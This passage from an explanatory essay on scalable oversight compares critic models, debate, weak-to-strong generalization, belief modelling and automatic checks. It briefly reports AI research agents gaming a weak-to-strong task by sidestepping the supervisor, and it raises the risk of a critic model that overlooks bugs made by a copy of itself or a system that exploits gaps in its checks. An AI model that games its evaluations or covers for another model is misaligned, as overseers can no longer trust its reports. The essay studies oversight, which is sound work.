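Krueger sees a use for it there. He suggests that assistance could make a system's behaviour more robust on tasks people can already judge, with unaided and assisted judgments serving as separate safety filters. A developer would release a system only if both found it safe. Suppose unaided reviewers miss 20% of unsafe systems and assisted reviewers miss 10%. If their mistakes are independent, only 2% get past both. If the unaided reviewers miss everything that the assisted ones miss, 10% get through and the extra filter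 achieves nothing. Requiring both to approve would also block more safe systems. (These numbers are invented.)

The confirmation-bias studies suggest keeping the two groups of reviewers apart, since people who know the model's answer tend to shift towards it. They also show why unaided judgment might be useful even if it's no more accurate. The ten people who worked without AI were right 73% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, the two would have agreed on about 62% of questions and been right on 89% of those. Their actual mistakes probably overlap more, because some questions are hard for both people and the model.

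Krueger later added what he called his main objection, a "chicken-and-egg" problem. If people judge a system safe with the help of an AI assistant, their conclusion depends on the assistant being safe, and he doesn't think anyone has shown how to build a safe assistant. In the recursive scheme he helped propose in 2018, people judge the first assistant without help. But an assistant that behaves well on simple tasks people can check may not behave well when it helps with harder ones.

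The experiments reduce this problem but don't remove it. A reviewer told that line 40 of a program has a bug can check line 40 without having to trust the critic. Contractors deleted many of CriticGPT's false alarms this way. It is harder for the reviewer to catch a bug that the critic leaves out. A developer might tolerate a critic that sometimes overlooks bugs by accident, since human reviewers would have missed many of them anyway. It would be much worse if the critic systematically overlooked the kinds of bugs that the system in training produced, which is a real possibility when both are copies of one model.

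Several commenters disagreed with Krueger. In the longest reply, one argued that the danger comes from how capable a system is, whatever job people give it, so if developers keep training larger models, refusing to align them on complex tasks means the models are just as dangerous and people have less help. The commenter preferred asking developers to stop building such large models. Someone who appears to be Krueger replied that the two requests were compatible and likely to succeed or fail together, and that avoiding reinforcement learning might delay the arrival of AI agents for a long time. Another commenter pointed out that a few lines of code can turn a system that only answers questions into an agent, by repeatedly asking it what to do next and then doing it.

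This is a strong objection to relying on simple tasks for safety. A very capable model can be dangerous even if its developer uses it only to summarise reports. But the reply doesn't solve the chicken-and-egg problem, because needing help from a trustworthy assistant doesn't show that one exists.

Another commenter expected AI companies to work on superhuman training methods anyway, because they would profit from them, and wanted safety researchers to concentrate on feedback about human values and wellbeing. CriticGPT fits this prediction fairly well, since it came from an AI company and made it easier to find bugs in code, which many customers would pay for. But it was made by a team that OpenAI had set up to work on safety. The objection is about who should do the research, which doesn't affect whether a method can help raters.

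Another reply was that making simple systems safe also advances their capabilities. Krueger had called for systems that learn more from each human judgment, and such systems would be more useful for almost anything. Krueger, who again appears to be the respondent, largely agreed but said researchers should try to do less ambitious things properly instead of starting with the most ambitious ones. If getting more from each label and improving the labels both make AI more capable, then their effect on capabilities can't be a reason to prefer one kind of research over the other.

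### Do AI companies use assisted feedback?

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues wrote that there was "no documented case" of frontier AI companies using such scalable oversight protocols in production. The CriticGPT project is close to a counterexample. McAleese and colleagues, working at OpenAI with the contractors who trained ChatGPT, found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT's training data. But they present this as an experiment and don't report that OpenAI corrected the labels or trained a released model on them. Their paper therefore supports the claim, at least as of 2024.

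The claim also depends on what counts as a protocol. Bodkin and colleagues themselves quote an OpenAI researcher who says that staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of Astra, the company's flagship model, to read the work of another. They also cite the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, who describes automatic reviews that check AI-written code, with people stepping in only for exceptions. So both companies seem to use AI to oversee AI. But they use it to check research and code, and neither account describes a person using the help to give better labels for training.

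Companies publish little about how they collect preference labels, as Lambert complains, and they have commercial reasons to keep a successful method secret. A company could easily show raters a model-written critique beside each answer, and outsiders would find this hard to detect. The lack of a documented case is therefore only weak evidence that no company does it.

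## What does each term exclude?

Whether OpenAI or Anthropic already practises scalable oversight depends partly on which methods the term covers. A model that reviews another model's code fits some definitions and not others. The definitions are easier to apply as questions about a method:

1. Does it get more training out of a sound evaluation that is too expensive to repeat for every example? (Scalable oversight, 2016 sense)
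2. Is it meant to keep working once the system is better at the task than its judge? (Scalable oversight, later sense)
3. Does it aim to give better feedback about what a person wants than that person could give alone and unaided? (Super-human feedback)

The 2016 sense excludes methods that correct mistaken judgments, because Amodei and colleagues assumed that the thorough evaluation was right. The later sense excludes methods that work only while the judge is more capable than the system. Krueger's term excludes anything that makes judgments cheaper but isn't meant to improve them, and anything that never affects training. The last two questions are about purpose, so a "yes" doesn't mean that the method works.

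| Method | More from an expensive evaluation? | Meant for systems better than their judge? | Aims to beat one unaided person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | Yes: it spends evaluations where they should teach most | No: the judge makes the same mistakes | No: the same person judges in the same way |
| Ordinary reward model | Yes: it scores outputs nobody has looked at | No: it learns the raters' mistakes too | No: it aims to predict raters, though it may average out some noise |
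| AI feedback at human parity | Yes, if it stands in for costly human judgments | No: matching people is not enough where people fail | No: it aims to match the person |
| Expert panel | No: each label costs more | No: the system can overtake the panel too | Yes, if the panel tries to judge as a better-informed H would |
| Debate | Sometimes: the judge may need to read only a small part of a long task | Yes: the debaters find the flaws and the judge only has to recognise them | Yes: the judge hears objections they might have missed |
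| Weak-to-strong generalization | No: it assumes that nobody can supply a sound evaluation | Depends on whether supervision can succeed without a better supervisor | No, unless the method corrects the labels before training |
| Modelling the rater's beliefs | No: it corrects evaluations instead of saving them | Yes, on a broad reading: it is for behaviour that raters misunderstand | Depends on whether "feedback" means the rater's score or the corrected one |
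| Automatic checks, such as unit tests | Yes, when a check stands in for a longer inspection | Partly: a cleverer system can't argue with the check but may exploit its gaps | Sometimes: a check can beat a person on the things it covers |
| Monitoring after release | No: it doesn't train the system | Depends on whether oversight includes monitoring | No, unless someone trains on the results |

Debate comes closest to a "yes" on all three questions, and a single experiment can test it against the last two. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with unopposed consultancy and with a judge who answered without help. The judges were language models weaker than the debaters. The comparison with the unaided judge is relevant to super-human feedback, and the difference in ability is relevant to the later sense of scalable oversight.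 But using a model in place of a human judge can't show whether the feedback reflects what a particular person wants.

### Students that outperform their teachers

Unlike debate, weak-to-strong generalization leaves the labels as poor as they are and relies on the system in training to learn something better from them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and kept its mistakes. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct answers to estimate the best it could do.

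They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Suppose the small model identifies the more accurate of two flood summaries 60% of the time, and the large model reaches 90% when trained on correct answers. If the large model reaches 75% when trained on the small model's labels, it has recovered half the gap, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that it does no better than the small model, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers.

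A student can outperform its supervisor because it already knows a lot from pretraining and may need the labels only to identify the task. Burns and colleagues found that students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but the size of the gain varied greatly. On 22 standard language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half the performance gap. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% of the gap when the two models were close in size, but almost none with the smallest supervisors. In predicting which ChatGPT answers people preferred, the task most like learning what people want, students usually recovered only about 10%.

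Some simple changes helped, though none worked well everywhere. The most successful one on the language datasets rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess, training a series of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before, helped. For the ChatGPT preferences, extra training on the text of the conversations, without the human choices, raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points.

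The main danger is that the student learns to imitate its supervisor. A student that reproduced its supervisor's labels perfectly would also reproduce the errors, so its PGR would be 0. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this imitation, since students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data.

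This problem could be worse with human supervisors. The larger students were less likely to copy the small models' mistakes, perhaps because those mistakes were hard to predict. But language models learn from human writing, and future ones will probably be very good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes. If raters reliably fall for confident flood summaries, a capable student could easily learn that pattern. Burns and colleagues also point out that their models had probably read human-written text about many of the test tasks. Superhuman abilities may be harder to bring out because nobody has written examples of them.

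The student's training labels in the experiments were not super-human feedback, because nobody tried to make them better. But Burns and colleagues hoped that the method could eventually produce superhuman reward models, which would help train other systems. Labels from such a reward model could be super-human feedback for those systems, even though the reward model had learned from weak labels.

It is less clear whether weak-to-strong generalization is scalable oversight in the later sense. Burns and colleagues treat the two as complementary. In their usage, scalable oversight improves people's ability to supervise, while their method aims for good behaviour where people can't supervise reliably. The forum post *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* likewise calls them orthogonal approaches to the same problem, and another post, *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with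 scalable oversight*, says either could solve the problem alone if it worked perfectly. But if scalable oversight means any method for people to supervise superhuman models, weak-to-strong generalization seems to belong to it, as *Is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique* points out.

Bowman and colleagues' definition of scalable oversight leaves open whether the supervisor has to improve or only the supervised system. But they did want people to have good grounds for trusting the result. Weak-to-strong generalization is less able to provide those grounds, because when the student disagrees with a label, the supervisor can't tell which of them is wrong.

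### Later results

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still describes the same three-step procedure and measure. Recent evidence about larger gaps in ability is mixed. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when supervisor and student are closer in size. For example, a student with 7 billion parameters improved more with a supervisor of the same size than with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. This is discouraging for the later sense of scalable oversight, which is about what happens as the gap widens. But a 7-billion-parameter student with a 3-billion-parameter supervisor also gained more than a 3-billion-parameter student with a 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor. A larger student may therefore help, though the supervisor was larger in that pair too.

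Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the set-up as a proxy for scalable oversight. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences. They used two small open-weight models, with half a billion parameters for the supervisor and four billion for the student, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed and tested their own methods, and reached 0.97 in five days at a cost of about $18,000. On new datasets, the agents' best method scored 0.94 for mathematics and 0.47 for code. Their second-best scored 0.75 for mathematics but made the results for code worse.

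In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR score each time. Calculating that score requires the correct answers, so nobody could provide it for a superhuman system. Some agents also found ways around the problem they were supposed to solve. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor and told the student to choose that answer. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries.

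Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system, but the half-point gain was not statistically significant. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 in the original experiment. They suspect that they didn't draw out the larger model's own preferences well enough for the method to work. The 0.97 is no evidence that the approach succeeds on large models, though one trial of one method is too little to show that it fails on them.

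The method they tried on Sonnet 4 doesn't take the supervisor's labels at face value. It estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong about each example and combines this with the strong model's own view. Suppose the strong model gives summary B an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor picks A, and on pairs like this the supervisor is right 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that B is better is

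$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 73\%$$

The student then trains on a 73% preference for B, although the supervisor chose A. (The numbers are invented.) If the estimates are good, the student receives a better signal than the supervisor gave. Krueger never specified whether the feedback is the supervisor's choice or the preference the student trains on.

### Correcting for what the rater believed

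*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) raises the same question. Lang and Forré try to work out what the rater thought was happening, and then interpret the feedback in light of that belief. For example, if raters reward a robotic hand that only appears to be grasping an object, the system should learn that they like grasping. This method doesn't help the rater judge better or train a student to see past the rater's mistakes.

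In their theory, a rater cares about certain features of an output, each with its own weight $w_k$. The rater's score depends on how far they believe each feature is present, $b_k$. The output's real value to them depends on how far it is actually present, $t_k$:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k b_k w_k \qquad\qquad \text{value} = \sum_k t_k w_k$$

Suppose our rater wants a flood summary to be clear and faithful to the report. Summary A is clear but wrong about the dam, and the rater mistakenly believes it is faithful. Summary B is faithful but clumsy, and the rater recognises both. The rater gives A a 5 and B a 4, which favours A if we take the scores at face value.

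If we know what the rater believed, we can infer from B's score that faithfulness is worth 4 to them. They gave A a 5 because they thought it was both faithful and clear, so clarity is worth 1. But A isn't faithful, so its real value to the rater is 1, while B's is 4. We can therefore infer from the scores that the rater would want B, even though they scored A higher.

This requires someone to know both what the rater believed and which summary was faithful. A developer who knew both could just tell the rater which one was faithful. The weights of 4 and 1 could still help because they also apply to thousands of summaries the rater never sees.

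The correction can also fail if the rater's beliefs leave something out. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a person evaluates four pieces of code and never notices the security flaw in one of them. The scores contain no information about how much the person minds security flaws, so a system that seeks out flaws would fit the scores as well as one that avoids them. Adding a piece of code in which the person does notice a flaw solves the problem, even if they still miss the first one.

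Lang and Forré accept that nobody can describe a rater's beliefs exactly. They prove that a rougher model can be enough if it can represent everything the true one could and the scores leave no ambiguity. They suggest building one from a large pretrained AI model, whose internal features may include the concepts people use. The proposal is preliminary, and the paper is entirely theoretical.

They present their work as scalable oversight in the later sense. A definition that requires a more capable overseer would exclude it, because the rater becomes no more capable. It seems more natural to count the corrected score as super-human feedback, since Krueger was interested in conveying a person's intentions to a system in training, and his original methods also allow a model to produce labels on the person's behalf. On that reading, a successful belief model gives super-human feedback, and so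 does a weak-to-strong method that successfully corrects labels to match what a person wants, but weak-to-strong generalization from uncorrected labels does not.

### Checks that need no rater

Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, can catch mistakes that a person reading the code would miss. Proof checkers are stricter, accepting a formal proof only if every step follows, no matter how capable the system that wrote it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these and other rewards that don't need a new human judgment for every output.

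The August 2026 survey separates three properties of a reward: its cost, its independence from the model in training, and its validity (whether it captures what people intended). A low cost helps with the 2016 problem. Independence matters for the later sense because a model might persuade a person but can't persuade a proof checker. Super-human feedback depends mostly on validity.

Automatic scoring can take a lot of work to set up. If every programming task needs its own tests, someone has to write them, so Yang and colleagues classify task-specific tests with other supervision that people supply example by example. A game's rules, by contrast, can be used to score any number of new matches.

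Validity is harder to ensure. Suppose a program checks that every figure in a flood summary also appears in the report. It would find wrong figures faster and more accurately than any rater. But it would also approve a summary that says the report recommends a 40-metre dam, because the report mentions one before rejecting it. Training a model on this check alone would not reward it for getting the recommendation right.

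Formal proofs have a similar weakness. Yang and colleagues note that a proof checker can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the theorem a mathematician had in mind, so it may certify a valid proof of the wrong statement.

As with AI judges, approving bad answers usually does more damage than rejecting good ones. If the approved bad answers follow a pattern a model can exploit, training can stall or collapse. Better benchmark scores don't prove that the check was sound. According to the survey, even random rewards have improved some models, apparently because training reinforced habits the models already had.

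An automatic check is therefore super-human feedback if its designers use it to train a system on something H wants and expect it to judge that better than H can. It doesn't have to cover everything H wants, because Krueger's definition sets no minimum for how much of a person's intentions the feedback must convey. A developer could reasonably claim to have super-human feedback on wrong figures, but not on flood summaries in general.

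### Mistaking one result for another

Confusing the terms can make a cost saving look like better judgment. Suppose H spends two minutes on each pair of summaries and picks the one H would choose after a thorough evaluation 70% of the time. An AI rater picks that summary equally often. H's labels cost $1 each and the AI rater's cost a tenth of a cent, so $1,000 buys a developer 1,000 labels from H or a million from the AI rater. The million labels will probably produce a better reward model, and the developer may conclude that the AI rater is a better judge. Training separate reward models on 1,000 labels from each source would give a fairer comparison. If the advantage disappears, it came from the extra labels that the lower price bought. This matters because a million labels can also teach a model the AI rater's biases very thoroughly.

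The opposite mistake is to dismiss a better label because it is expensive. At $30 an hour, the panel that spends 48 hours on one pair of summaries charges $1,440 for a label. A two-minute pick costs far less, but Mallen and Belrose found that once the budget was large enough, it was better to buy good labels than weak ones, even at ten times the price. Without thorough evaluations, nobody could have known that H and the AI rater were both right 70% of the time.

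A third mistake is to treat success on tasks that people can judge as evidence about systems that they can't. CriticGPT found bugs that experienced programmers could confirm once it had pointed them out. This makes it useful for improving feedback now, but is little evidence of how it would perform on code that no programmer could follow. A high PGR is open to the same objection, because researchers can calculate it only where they already have the right answers. The result would be more convincing if they fixed the method, then tested it unchanged on a much stronger model and new tasks. Burns and colleagues partly did this by holding back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks, though they checked their methods against correct answers many times during development.
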